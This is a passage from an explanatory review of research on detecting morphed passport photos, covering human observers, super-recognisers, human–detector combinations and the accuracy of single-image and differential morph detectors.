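Viewers in the 2017 study had a trusted photo to compare with. In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) tested people who had only the suspect photos, as an officer might with a first application. The 80 participants, all visitors to a public event, viewed sets of ten photos, half of them morphs. At first they knew only that they should look for digitally manipulated images. Everyone then read the tips from the 2017 study. Half of the participants also practised on 20 pairs of photos, picking the morph in each pair and learning the answer at once, while the other half did an unrelated search task. Both groups then judged new sets of photos.

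Results like these need a measure that separates skill from suspicion. A viewer who calls nearly every photo a morph will catch nearly every morph without being able to tell them apart from bona fide photos. The measure d′ ("d-prime") corrects for this:

d′ = z(share of morphs flagged) − z(share of bona fide photos flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who flags 70% of both morphs and bona fide photos has a d′ of 0, while someone who flags 84% of morphs and 16% of bona fide photos has a d′ of about 2.

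The results for 50/50 morphs were as follows. The d′ values are averages of individual scores, so they differ slightly from values calculated from the group percentages.

| Group | Stage | Morphs flagged | Bona fide photos flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tips and practice | Before | 52% | 27% | 0.56 |
| Tips and practice | After | 85% | 7% | 2.69 |
| Tips only | Before | 59% | 23% | 0.96 |
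| Tips only | After | 75% | 7% | 2.32 |

Both groups improved greatly. The group that practised gained more, and the difference was statistically significant, but most of the improvement came without practice. Part of that improvement may not be skill, because the tips told people what kind of manipulation to expect, which an instruction to look for "manipulated" photos does not.

### More realistic morphs

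Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, repeated the 2018 procedure but used morphs without the obvious flaws and rewrote the tips to suit the new images. Again there were 80 participants, half of whom practised with feedback.

This time the training had no effect. Participants' accuracy in the practice task was 51.3%, about chance level. It was 54% on the first five pairs and 47% on the last five. Neither group improved from the test before training to the one after.

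A second experiment used a simpler task in which 40 people judged single photos. Those who had read the tips were right 57.1% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with tips flagged 59% of the morphs but also 45% of the bona fide photos.

The researchers then tested the morphs outside the laboratory. On a university campus, 47 students approached a total of 1,410 strangers, showed each one a passport-sized photo and asked whether it was a photo of the student. The photo showed either the student, somebody similar, or a morph of the two.

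| Photo shown | "Is this a photo of me?" Yes | "Is it a morph?" Yes, after reading the tips |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
| A morph | 49% | 64% |
| Somebody else | 16% | 44% |

Few people noticed the manipulation unprompted. When the students asked for any reason not to accept the picture as an ID photo, only 15 of the 470 people who had seen a morph mentioned something like computer editing, and another 14 said the face looked odd. After reading the tips, participants did better than chance, with a d′ of 0.73, but they also suspected more than a third of the genuine photos.

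Acceptance varied widely around the 49% average, with some students accepted by all ten people who saw their morph and others by none. In 19 pairs, the two students showed the same morph to different strangers, and in 18 of those pairs the morph worked better for one student than for the other. Counting only the more successful student in each pair raised the acceptance rate to 62%. The imbalance within pairs makes fraud harder, because a morph that passes easily for the accomplice may be a poor likeness of the impostor.

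Kramer and colleagues also trained a simple computer model on 172 images and tested it on 20 others, repeating this 100 times with different images. The model compressed each picture into 67 numbers and found the single dimension that best separated morphs from bona fide photos. It classified 68.4% of the test images correctly, with a d′ of 1.01, higher than the best human result in the study. The comparison favours the model somewhat, since it learned from many more labelled examples than any person saw and its test images came from the same sources as its training images. Still, the result shows that the pictures contained usable evidence of morphing that people failed to see.

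### Why the experiments disagree

The practice task gives the clearest comparison between the two sets of results. People picked the morph out of a pair 89% of the time in 2018 and 51% of the time in 2019, when the procedure was the same but the morphs were different. The tips used in 2017 and 2018 taught viewers to spot flaws in poorly made morphs, so they were little help once those flaws were gone. Robertson, Kramer and Burton had warned in 2017 that their morphs were unsophisticated and that their results might underestimate how often people would accept better ones.

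Unwarned viewers accepted fewer morphs in 2019 (49%) than in 2017 (68%), though the later morphs were more realistic. Realism makes the blending harder to see, but it does not make the picture look more like the traveller. Kramer and colleagues offer several reasons for the drop. Their pairs of people may have been less alike, a live face gives more information than a second photo, and someone who makes one judgement may take more care than someone who makes 49. The 2017 experiment also tested each morph against only one of its contributors, who may by chance have been the better match.

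According to the trade publication Biometric Update, David Robertson told the face morphing workshop of May 2026 that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of 50/50 morphs, and that making them aware of morphing improved this by only 10 percent. The two-thirds is evidently the 68% from the 2017 experiment, but the published effect of the warning in that experiment was 47 points. The 2018 study did find a ten-point difference, with people who had practised flagging 85% of the 50/50 morphs and people who had only read the tips flagging 75%. The report may have combined the two studies, or Robertson may have presented newer data. Since Biometric Update names no study, the published 2017 figures are better evidence about warnings, at least for morphs with visible flaws. For realistic morphs, the 2019 results suggest that even a ten-point gain may be optimistic.

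### Tests on professionals

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, recruited 469 professionals from more than 40 countries, including border guards, passport and visa staff, document examiners and face comparison specialists, as well as 103 students. Participants worked online at their own pace and could enlarge the images.

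In the differential task, the professionals judged 400 pairs of photos, each showing a trusted photo next to a suspect one, and decided whether the suspect photo was bona fide or morphed. In the single-image task, 410 of them judged 180 photos without a trusted photo for comparison. Random guessing would score 50% on either task.

| Occupation | Participants (differential task) | Accuracy with a trusted photo | Accuracy with the suspect photo alone |
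|---|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 44 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 40 | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 30 | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Border guards | 30 | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Case handlers (passports, visas, ID) | 150 | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| ID experts | 53 | 63.1% | 57.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 38 | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Students | 103 | 56.9% | Not tested |

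Professionals averaged 64.1% with a trusted photo and 59.0% without one. Individual scores with a trusted photo ranged from about 20% to 99.5%, so scores varied far more between individuals than between occupations. Only the face comparison experts clearly stood out from other professionals. The border guards' figures need caution because there were only 30 guards and the published table gives the same two averages for a miscellaneous group of 84 people, which looks like a copying error in one row.

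Scores did not rise steadily with seniority. Second-line examiners, who support the front line and handle harder documents, scored about 8 points higher than first-line examiners, while third-line examiners, who work in central units, scored only 5 points higher than the first line. EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary for general readers, attributes the 8-point advantage to the most senior examiners, but the original table shows it for the second line. Length of training in comparing faces made no significant difference on the differential task. People with 6 to 12 months of training scored 67.6%, and people with more than five years scored 62.5%.

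The high proportion of morphs makes these scores harder to interpret. Godage and colleagues define accuracy as the average of the share of morphs caught and the share of bona fide photos passed, but their published scores fit a plain count of correct answers. By that count, an observer who always answered "morph" would have scored 96% on the 400 pairs, 384 of which contained a morph. The same observer would have scored 67% on the single-image test, where two-thirds of the photos were morphs, and would have beaten the average of every occupation. A group's score can therefore reflect its members' tendency to suspect a morph as well as their skill at detecting one.

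With digital images and a trusted photo for comparison, the observers flagged 61% of ordinary morphs and 37% of bona fide photos, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Each person judged only 16 bona fide pairs, although hundreds of people took part. Without a trusted photo, they flagged 62% of digital morphs and 45% of digital bona fide photos. After the images were printed and scanned, they flagged 68% of the morphs and 60% of the bona fide photos, which is close to guessing. An officer with this false alarm rate would send more than half of honest applicants for further checks.

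Observers' average accuracy on the differential test rose from 57.5% over the first 100 pairs to 69.5% over the last 100. The EINSTEIN Consortium calls this effect small, but it is as large as the gap between the best and worst professional groups. Godage and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that training with many examples would work, but there are other possible explanations. Observers saw their running score after every hundred pairs and may have realised that nearly all the pairs contained morphs. They may also have become familiar with the faces, since the test used only 48 people. There was no clear improvement on the single-image test.

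### Training for officials

Fari (2022), in *E learning Facial Comparison*, reports that the Norwegian police name impostors and morphing as the two kinds of document misuse that particularly threaten public security. Under the Norwegian ID Centre's *First-line courses*, front-line staff take a digital course and then a classroom course, where they practise on genuine and falsified documents with magnifiers and ultraviolet light and learn a method for comparing faces. A second-line course covers technical document control for people who advise or train front-line staff.

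Document inspection cannot expose a morph in a genuine passport, so only the face comparison training could help against morphing. The evidence that it does is mixed. The face comparison experts did best in the 2022 tests, but longer training did not bring higher scores, and people who are good at comparing faces may be more likely to become specialists. Godage and colleagues knew of no comprehensive programme that taught people to detect morphs; at most, it was one topic in courses on documents or face comparison.

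In *Improving face morph detection with the pairs training effect*, Flack (2023) found that people detected morphs more accurately in pairs than alone. The weaker member of each pair remained more accurate when working alone afterwards. A passport office could adopt pair working more easily than a border post, where travellers are queuing.

### Super-recognisers

Another approach is to select people with exceptional face-recognition ability. In *Solving the Border Control Problem*, Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016) gave two face-matching tests to seven super-recognisers, who as a group beat ordinary participants on both. But the 2017 experiment showed that matching strangers' faces and noticing a morph are different skills, so these results don't show whether super-recognisers would also be good at detecting morphs.

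In *Does the 'super recogniser' advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated*, Busch, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested 89 super-recognisers and 92 ordinary recognisers. Each person compared a trusted photo with a suspect photo for 15 seconds and decided whether the suspect photo was manipulated. Half of the suspect photos in one test and a quarter in the other were manipulated. The super-recognisers did better on both tests, and both groups did better than chance.

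About half of the manipulated photos were morphs, and the others were retouched or had a different person's face swapped in, so the overall scores do not measure morph detection alone. When the full study appeared in 2025, Christoph Busch told Norwegian SciTech News (*Super-recognizers*, 2025) that super-recognisers were significantly better than the control group at detecting morphs in particular and also at recognising authentic photos. Their better recognition of authentic photos means they were not just more suspicious.

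Robertson recommended at the 2026 workshop that border agencies station super-recognisers at the front of the line. Frøy Løvåsdal of Norway's National Police Directorate, who worked on the 2025 study, is more cautious and thinks they are most promising as a kind of mentor, whose way of examining faces could improve the training of others. Løvåsdal also says that both people and current algorithms find the best morphs almost impossible to detect. Eye tracking has shown researchers roughly which areas of a face super-recognisers look at, but not what they see there.

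Super-recognisers make up only about 2% of the population, so an agency would have to test its staff to find them. Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, found that such a test should resemble the job. They ranked 787 participants by their scores on one of two manipulation tests and looked at how the top 5% did on the other. When one of the tests was used for ranking, the top 5% were more than 8.5 points above the average accuracy for all participants on the other. Ranking people by their own ratings of their skill with faces worked less well.

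### Combining judgements

An agency can also pool the judgements of several people. Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd–powered Face Manipulation Detection*, combined examiners' decisions, weighting them by confidence, experience and response time. Pooling improved accuracy, especially when it took confidence into account. It may not work for every kind of false image. For faces generated entirely by AI, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* cites one study in which pooling helped and another in which it did not.

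People's judgments can also be combined with software. In a 2022 study, Godage and colleagues found that the best detector with access to a trusted photo was about 98% accurate on their images, while another detector flagged every photo as a morph and so did no better than chance. Averaging people's judgments with the second detector's output would not have helped, so the benefit of combining them depends on how accurate the software is and when the decision is left to people.

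Ibsen and colleagues tried several combinations on the two manipulation tests. Their detector scored each suspect photo from 0 (manipulated) to 1 (bona fide), with a threshold of 0.5. They used each person's stated confidence to put human answers on the same scale. "Bona fide" answers scored from 0.6 (unsure) to 1.0 (very sure), and "manipulated" answers scored from 0.5 (unsure) down to 0.1 (very sure).

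Averaging the two scores for every photo gave an accuracy of 68%, worse than the detector alone. Accuracy was higher with a rule that used the average only when the detector's score fell within a band of uncertainty and otherwise left the decision to the detector. For example, if the band runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the detector gives a photo 0.45 and an examiner answers "bona fide" with a score of 0.9, the average is 0.675 and the photo passes. A photo that the detector scores 0.2 or 0.55 never reaches the examiner. Ibsen and colleagues set the actual band so that examiners would see about 20% of the photos.

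They also trained a small program, a support vector machine (SVM), to combine the two scores for each photo. The error rates below are calculated from their published accuracy, precision and recall. "Missed" is the share of all manipulated photos, including retouched and swapped faces, that passed as bona fide.

| Decision made by | Half of photos manipulated: missed | False alarms | Accuracy | A quarter manipulated: missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
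|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 26% | 43% | 65.5% | 15% | 41% | 65.3% |
| Detector alone | 10% | 40% | 75.0% | 27% | 24% | 75.0% |
| Detector, with people for uncertain cases | 17% | 25% | 79.1% | 29% | 17% | 79.8% |
| SVM using both scores every time | 37% | 5% | 79.0% | 32% | 10% | 84.8% |

The combinations are more accurate overall because they raise fewer false alarms, but they miss more manipulated photos than the detector alone, by a wide margin in the first test. This is partly because the band ended at 0.5, so people saw only photos that the detector had narrowly judged to be manipulated. They could clear a bona fide photo but could not catch a morph that the detector had passed. In the second test, a system that passed every photo would also have been 75% accurate, since three-quarters of the photos were bona fide.

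This may still be a good trade-off. Few real applications contain a morph, so false alarms would make up most of an office's workload, and an examiner who can clear some of them reduces the need for other checks. An agency mainly worried about missed morphs would want examiners to also review applications that narrowly passed.

People in these experiments may have been unusually suspicious, because the instructions said that a system had flagged every suspect photo for inspection. That might help explain why they rejected more than 40% of the bona fide ones. They did not see the detector's score, though an officer at work might see it. Ibsen and colleagues cite an earlier study of deepfake videos with more than 15,000 participants. People who knew an algorithm's prediction were more accurate than either people or the algorithm alone, but they also tended to agree with the algorithm.

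## Laboratory studies of detectors that see only the submitted photo

Kramer and colleagues found in 2019 that a simple computer model outperformed human viewers at detecting morphs, which shows that morphs contain evidence people miss. Single-image detectors (S-MAD) measure such evidence in the pixels of the submitted photo and turn it into a score. According to Biometric Update, Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana called single-image detection inherently difficult at the May 2026 workshop on face morphing. There is no reference image, photos vary in quality, new ways of making morphs keep appearing, and false alarms can have serious consequences.

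Most laboratory studies summarise a detector by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same. At an equal error rate of 5%, a detector misses one morph in 20 and flags one bona fide photo in 20. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

### Traces of blending

Skin has an irregular texture of pores, fine lines and hairs. When a morph averages two faces, their unrelated textures partly cancel out, and features that do not line up leave faint double edges. Early detectors used texture measurements that researchers had designed by hand. One of the best known, the local binary pattern, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. A pixel of brightness 120 with neighbours of 125, 118, 130, 119, 121, 122, 110 and 115 gives 10101100. Eight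 digits allow 256 patterns, and the detector counts how often each one occurs in the face. A support vector machine, trained on labelled photos to separate morphs from bona fide photos, then turns the counts into a score.

*Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection*, a 2020 survey by Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues, found that texture methods were accurate on digital photos but performed poorly when the camera, image quality or printing changed.

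An image's frequencies hold similar evidence. A Fourier transform separates a picture into wave patterns, from broad shifts in brightness to pixel-to-pixel changes, and measures the strength of each. In ordinary photos, the strength falls steadily as the detail gets finer, and blending disturbs this decline. *SelfMAD* (Ivanovska, Todorov and colleagues, 2025) associates GAN morphs with regular geometric patterns in the frequencies and diffusion morphs with abnormal concentrations.

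Detectors can also look for camera noise. The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, so each camera leaves its own faint pattern in every picture, called photo response non-uniformity (PRNU). In Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*, Christoph Busch compares this pattern to a fingerprint and explains that a morph contains a mixture of two patterns instead of one. A detector isolates the pattern by subtracting a smoothed copy of the photo from the original, which leaves mostly noise. In an equal blend, each camera's pattern has half its usual strength. The random noise that differs from photo to photo weakens by about 30%, because averaging two independent sources of equal noise divides it by √2.

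Published equal error rates for camera-noise detectors vary widely. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, list one with a rate of 2.2% on digital photos. Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, tested one on photo collections it was not trained on and found a rate between 29% and 32%.

Some detectors check whether the picture is physically possible. Highlights on the eyes and nose depend on where the lights stood, and a morph combines highlights from two photo sessions, which may not match any single lighting setup. Venkatesh and colleagues group reflection analysis with other image-quality methods, which did well on digital photos and less well on printed ones. Busch also mentions facial geometry, such as the area around the eyes when one contributor shows more of the white of the eye than the other.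 Geometry alone has been weak evidence, though, and one detector based on the arrangement of facial landmarks had an equal error rate of 32.7%.

### An early neural network, from photo to decision

Hand-designed measurements capture only the traces that researchers thought of, whereas a neural network learns measurements from examples. By the late 2010s, many detectors used neural networks. Ferrara and colleagues describe a typical design.

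The software first finds the eyes and the tip of the nose. It scales the photo so that the centres of the eyes are 150 pixels apart and cuts out a rectangle of 350 by 400 pixels around the nose, so every face has the same size and position. It then takes five overlapping squares from the rectangle, one at each corner and one in the middle, and passes each through the VGG-Face16 neural network. The early layers respond to edges and fine texture, and later layers to larger structures. The last layer gives the probability that the photo is a morph. The software averages the five probabilities and compares the result with a threshold.

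VGG-Face16 is a neural network already trained on 2.6 million photos to recognise faces. The researchers replaced its last layer and retrained it on 560 morphs and 560 bona fide photos of 280 people. Mirrored, rotated and cropped copies raised the total to 33,600 images without adding new people.

### R-FLoRA, a current detector

R-FLoRA starts from a far larger network, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with text descriptions. The version Ramachandra used has about 427 million parameters. Training leaves these fixed and changes only 9.3 million added parameters, which steer CLIP towards signs of morphing.

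1. The program resizes the photo to 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 square patches.
2. It makes a lightly smoothed greyscale copy and applies a Laplacian filter, which measures how far each pixel departs from its surroundings. In a simple version of the filter, a pixel of brightness 110 among four neighbours of 100 scores 40, while a pixel on an even gradient scores 0. Skin texture and blending edges therefore stand out.
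3. For each patch, it records the mean, the variance and the energy (the mean of the squares) of the filter's output.
4. CLIP converts each patch into a long list of numbers that describes it in the context of the whole face. In CLIP's last three layers, the added parts adjust this conversion.
5. The three measurements from step 3 scale and shift each patch's description, which brings local detail back into CLIP's view of the face.
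6. A final stage gives more weight to the patches with the most useful evidence, combines them and produces a score between 0 and 1. The decision depends on whether the score passes the threshold.

The adjustment in step 4 replaces a layer's usual output, *TW*, with

*TW* + *αg* · *TAB*

Here *T* holds the patch descriptions, *W* is CLIP's fixed weights, *A* and *B* are small trainable matrices and *α* is a constant. The gate *g*, between 0 and 1, is computed from the average of the measurements in step 3. A photo gets almost no adjustment when *g* is near 0 and nearly the full adjustment when *g* is near 1.

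When Ramachandra removed the Laplacian branch, the equal error rate on the development photos rose from 4.9% to 15.8%. The fine detail thus provides much of the evidence, even with a model as large as CLIP. Adjusting 12 of CLIP's layers instead of three did not help, giving a rate of 9.8%.

Ramachandra built the test from four collections of real portraits that met passport photo standards and made seven types of morph from them: two with landmark methods, two with GANs and three with diffusion models.

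| Collection | Bona fide photos | Morphs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERET | 2,003 | 13,753 | Training or validation |
| FRGC | 1,276 | 6,365 | Training or validation |
| FRLL | 102 | 7,784 | Testing only |
| MS40 | 498 | 2,660 | Testing only |

The detector trained on either FERET or FRGC, with the other collection used to tune it. The results are averages over the morph types.

| Trained on | Tested on | Equal error rate | False alarms when 5% of morphs pass | False alarms when 1% of morphs pass |
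|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET | FRLL | 7.1% | 7.7% | 18.2% |
| FERET | MS40 | 15.3% | 29.3% | 42.7% |
| FRGC | FRLL | 4.0% | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| FRGC | MS40 | 20.2% | 40.2% | 55.8% |

R-FLoRA had a lower equal error rate than nine other detectors in all four tests, though in the last its lead over the runner-up (21.7%) was within the margin of error. The differences between the two test collections matter more to a passport office. After training on FRGC, a detector set to miss one morph in 20 flagged 5% of the bona fide photos in FRLL and 40% of those in MS40, although both contain studio portraits of passport quality.

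### Training with too few morphs

Few morphs are available for training detectors. According to *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection* (2022), morph collections are a hundred times smaller than those for face recognition. Venkatesh and colleagues add that data protection rules and the licences on the original photos keep most morph collections private.

A GAN can generate portraits of people who do not exist, which developers can share without exposing anyone's biometric data. The SMDD collection contains 50,000 such portraits, which count as bona fide, and 30,000 morphs made from them. Half of the images are for training. All the morphs come from a single landmark method, so the collection has little variety in morphing despite its many faces.

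In the SYN-MAD 2022 competition, seven entries were trained on SMDD and tested on morphs of real people. *MADation* (Caldeira, Ozgur and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the results of five entries on three sets of landmark morphs and two sets of GAN morphs. Their average equal error rates range from 9.4% to 31.6%. One entry had an equal error rate of 0% on one landmark set but about 30% on both GAN sets. Another had its highest equal error rate, 41%, on the landmark set where two other entries had 0%.

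MADation also trains on SMDD and, like R-FLoRA, adapts CLIP with small added matrices, but without the Laplacian measurements. Caldeira and colleagues first tested CLIP without training it on morphs, by having it choose between two captions, one for a morph and one for a bona fide photo. The larger of two CLIP versions had an average equal error rate of 30%, and the smaller one 43%. Training only a final decision layer lowered both rates to about 20%, and adapting CLIP itself lowered both to about 12%. The smaller MADation version's equal error rate still ranged from 0% on one type of morph to 33% on another.

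SelfMAD trains a neural network to detect morphs without using any morphs. It slightly shifts and stretches a copy of a portrait, then blends the copy with the original, sometimes in only part of the face. The result has the misalignments of a blend but shows only one person. SelfMAD then adds regular patterns such as grids and stripes to the image's frequencies to imitate the traces that image generators leave. The network learns to separate these altered portraits from untouched ones and from ones with ordinary changes in colour, brightness or sharpness.

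Ivanovska and colleagues trained SelfMAD on the 25,000 bona fide portraits in SMDD's training set and tested it on 14 sets of morphs of real faces, where its equal error rate averaged 5.6%. The average was 7.1% with blending traces alone and 66%, worse than guessing, with frequency traces alone. The imitation frequency traces therefore helped only when combined with blending traces.

SelfMAD was weakest on three sets of morphs from one GAN, with equal error rates between 10% and 18%. The training portraits came from a GAN of the same family, so the network may have learned to treat some of that family's traces as normal. Ivanovska and colleagues, however, plan to improve the imitation traces.

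**One-class detectors** train only on bona fide photos and flag photos that differ from them. In principle they can catch any kind of morph, but the first attempt for single images had an error rate of roughly 50%. Many later versions compress a photo, rebuild it and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign of morphing. This can fail because a morph may be easier to rebuild than a bona fide photo.

Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SRL-MAD*, avoid the reconstruction test by working with frequencies. For each photo, they fit the usual decline in strength with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

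log *S*(*f*) ≈ *a* + *b* log *f*

*S* is the strength at frequency *f*, and *a* and *b* are fitted to the photo. Subtracting the fitted decline leaves only what is unusual about the photo. The program divides the remainder into rings from coarse to fine detail, learns a weight for each part of each ring, and reduces the rings to three bands and then to one number. A photo is suspect if its number is unlike those of bona fide photos.

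SRL-MAD also trained on the bona fide portraits in SMDD. Its average equal error rate over nine test sets was 4.8%, compared with 14.3% and 23.6% for two earlier one-class detectors and 10.3% for the best of three detectors trained on SMDD's morphs. Its error rate ranged from 0% to 16.5% and was highest on a set of ordinary landmark morphs. SelfMAD++, the successor to SelfMAD, averaged 1.0% on the same sets. Training a detector on examples of what morphing does to a picture therefore still seems to help, even if the examples are imitations.

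### Familiar and unfamiliar morphs

The central weakness of single-image detection is that a detector can be nearly perfect on one collection of photos and poor on the next. Ferrara and colleagues compared four networks, some of which had first learned from photos of all kinds of objects and the others from faces. They tested the networks on two collections of digital photos that they had not used for training. One contains 100 carefully finished morphs that resemble the training morphs, and the other contains 1,082 morphs with visible flaws.

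| Network | Originally trained on | Equal error rate, morphs like the training ones | Equal error rate, visibly flawed morphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Objects | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| VGG19 | Objects | 4.3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-Face16 | Faces | 0.9% | 8.4% |
| VGG-Face2 | Faces | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The two face networks were the best on familiar morphs but made about ten times as many errors on morphs that look worse to a human. Ferrara and colleagues think the training photos contained too few such flaws for the networks to learn them. The threshold that suited the familiar morphs did not suit the flawed ones either. To catch 99% of the flawed morphs, VGG-Face16 had to flag 43% of the bona fide photos, whereas on the first collection it flagged none. The object networks did not have this problem, so a new collection does not always raise the error. But a developer who tested only on the first collection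 would have had no reason to reject the face networks.

In a broader comparison, Ivanovska and colleagues trained three existing detectors on each of five morph collections in turn and tested every version on the 14 sets used to test SelfMAD. Average equal error rates ranged from 17% to 53%. PW-MAD, which judges each pixel as well as the whole photo, averaged between 17% and 36% depending only on which morphs it was trained on.

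### Why published error rates disagree

Detectors usually do much better in their own developers' papers than in competing developers' papers. SelfMAD's equal error rate averaged 5.6% in its original study but ranged from 28% to 38% in Ramachandra's four tests. MADation's was about 12% in its original study and between 28% and 50% in Ramachandra's tests. Ramachandra used a larger share of diffusion morphs and different collections for training, which may account for part of the gap.

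The choice of training photos alone can greatly change a detector's error rate. Zhang, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025) designed a detector to cope with unknown attacks, using a vision transformer, the same type of network as CLIP's image model. In Ramachandra's tests on FRLL, it had an equal error rate of 15% after training on FERET and 43% after training on FRGC. Two other rival detectors each had identical equal error rates with either training collection, which suggests that Ramachandra did not retrain them.

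Detectors with the same name, training set and test morphs can have different published results. For MixFaceNet, a small network trained on SMDD, Caldeira and colleagues quote an equal error rate of 9% on the GAN morphs in one public FRLL collection, while Ivanovska and colleagues report 39%. Differences in cropping and training details may explain the gap. A small difference between two detectors in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

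A benchmark is more informative when every detector is trained and tested on the same photos, as in SYN-MAD. It can then show which detector performs best on those morphs, and removing one component at a time can show where the performance comes from. It cannot measure the error rate at a passport office, which receives photos from many different cameras and morphs made by whatever methods fraudsters choose. The equal error rate is also optimistic, because the tester sets the threshold using the correct labels, while an office has to choose one beforehand. Tests on sequestered data remove some of these problems.

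The small number of bona fide photos also limits how precisely these studies can measure false alarms. The public FRLL benchmarks contain thousands of morphs but only 204 bona fide images, so each false alarm adds about 0.5 percentage points to the measured rate. A detector that flagged none of the 204 could still wrongly flag about 1.8% of honest applicants. The thousands of morphs, made from the same few faces, do not reduce this uncertainty.

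### Printed and scanned photos

According to Venkatesh and colleagues, most countries in 2020 had applicants hand in a printed photo, which the office then scanned. New Zealand, Estonia and Ireland were among those that accepted digital photos for renewals. Ramachandra writes that many countries now accept only digital photos, but printed photos are still used, including for postal applications in the United States.

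Printing and scanning weaken the evidence because most traces of morphing are in the finest detail. A printer spreads ink beyond the edges of each pixel, and a scanner blurs the picture again. Both also change colours and contrast and add noise. The scanner's pixels no longer line up with the original ones, which further disturbs any camera pattern. A bona fide photo goes through the same changes, so the two kinds of photo become more alike. The facial features remain, so a matcher can still recognise both contributors.

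Ferrara and colleagues had a professional photographer print their first collection on high-quality paper and then scanned the prints. They tested the same four networks twice, first after training on digital photos alone and then after further training on simulated prints, which they made by blurring digital photos and altering their colours and noise.

| Network | Equal error rate on printed photos, digital training only | Equal error rate on printed photos, with simulated prints in training |
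|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| VGG19 | 30.4% | 24.8% |
| VGG-Face16 | 11.3% | 6.1% |
| VGG-Face2 | 15.7% | 6.1% |

AlexNet did worst on the prints, though it had made almost no errors on either digital collection. Networks first trained on faces did better, perhaps because they rely less on pixel-level detail.

The equal error rates understate the drop in performance. At the threshold set for digital photos, AlexNet classified 43.5% of the printed and scanned photos correctly, the same result as flagging all 130 bona fide photos and all 100 morphs. Its scores for both kinds of photo had shifted towards the morph end of the scale.

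Simulated prints raised VGG-Face16's accuracy from 56.5% to 93.5%. But when set to miss at most 1% of morphs, it still flagged 43.8% of bona fide photos. Newer detectors may do better, but many of their developers, including R-FLoRA's, have tested them only on digital images. R-FLoRA's equal error rate on FRLL rose from 4% to more than 25% on the most heavily degraded digital copies, and Ramachandra expects that printed photos would require further calibration.

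## Laboratory studies of detectors that also see a trusted photo

Single-image detectors depend on traces of blending, but printing weakens these traces and unfamiliar kinds of morph may lack them. A differential detector (D-MAD) compares the passport photo with a trusted photo of the person presenting it, so it can estimate whether the passport photo contains anyone else. In principle this works for any kind of morph, because a morph must contain a second person to be useful to the fraudsters.

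### Taking the traveller out of the photo

Demorphing removes the traveller's face from the passport photo and compares the result with the traveller. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2018) demonstrated it on two datasets in *Face Demorphing*, where it revealed the passport's legitimate owner well enough for a gate to issue a warning.

The method treats a morph as a weighted average of two faces, which the software has aligned so that the eyes, noses and mouths coincide. At each pixel,

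*M* = (1 − *w*) · *A* + *w* · *T*

Here *M* is the brightness in the passport photo, *T* the brightness in the traveller's live photo, *A* the brightness in the other person's face and *w* the traveller's share of the blend. Rearranging the formula gives the missing face:

*A* = (*M* − *w* · *T*) / (1 − *w*)

A matcher then compares this reconstruction with the live photo. Subtracting the traveller's face from a bona fide photo of the traveller leaves a face that still looks like the traveller, so the two match. If the photo is a morph and an impostor is at the gate, the reconstruction looks like the accomplice and the match fails.

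Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the impostor's face and 200 in the accomplice's, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An equal blend gives 150. The software has the 150 and the 100 but not the weight used in the blend, so it must assume one. The table also shows an honest traveller, whose pixel is 100 in the live photo and 104 in the passport because the lighting differed slightly.

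| Assumed share of the traveller | Reconstruction from the morph | Reconstruction from the bona fide photo |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 171 | 106 |
| 0.5 (correct for this morph) | 200 | 108 |
| 0.7 | 267 | 113 |

The correct weight recovers the accomplice exactly. If the assumed weight is too low, the reconstruction is still 29% impostor, and the matcher may accept it. If it is too high, the result is brighter than white, so the software must cut it back to 255, which distorts the face. Raising the assumed weight also increases the honest traveller's difference from 4 to 6, then 8, then 13, so an operator who raises it to catch more morphs will also flag more honest people.

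Ismayilov and Spreeuwers (2026), in *SFDemorpher*, ran the 2018 method with its recommended weight of 0.3 and found that it often left much of the impostor in the reconstruction. Based on the pixel example, this would be expected whenever the impostor's real share is larger than that weight. Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, point out that morphing is rarely a simple weighted average, and that small errors in locating the facial landmarks can spoil the subtraction. However, the method needs no training and works with any matcher.

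### Subtracting embeddings

Software can also subtract the embeddings of the two photos instead of the pictures. Ulrich Scherhag, Christian Rathgeb, Johannes Merkle and Christoph Busch published the best-known version in 2020. It uses ArcFace embeddings, and a support vector machine (SVM) classifies the differences as those of a bona fide pair or a morph. The researchers trained only the SVM on morphs, so ArcFace could not pick up the peculiarities of a small morph collection.

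The differences contain more information than a matcher's single similarity score. Suppose one number in the embedding tends to shift with the lighting and another hardly changes for any one person. A difference of 0.3 is unremarkable in the first and suspicious in the second, but both might lower the score by the same amount. An SVM can learn to weigh them differently.

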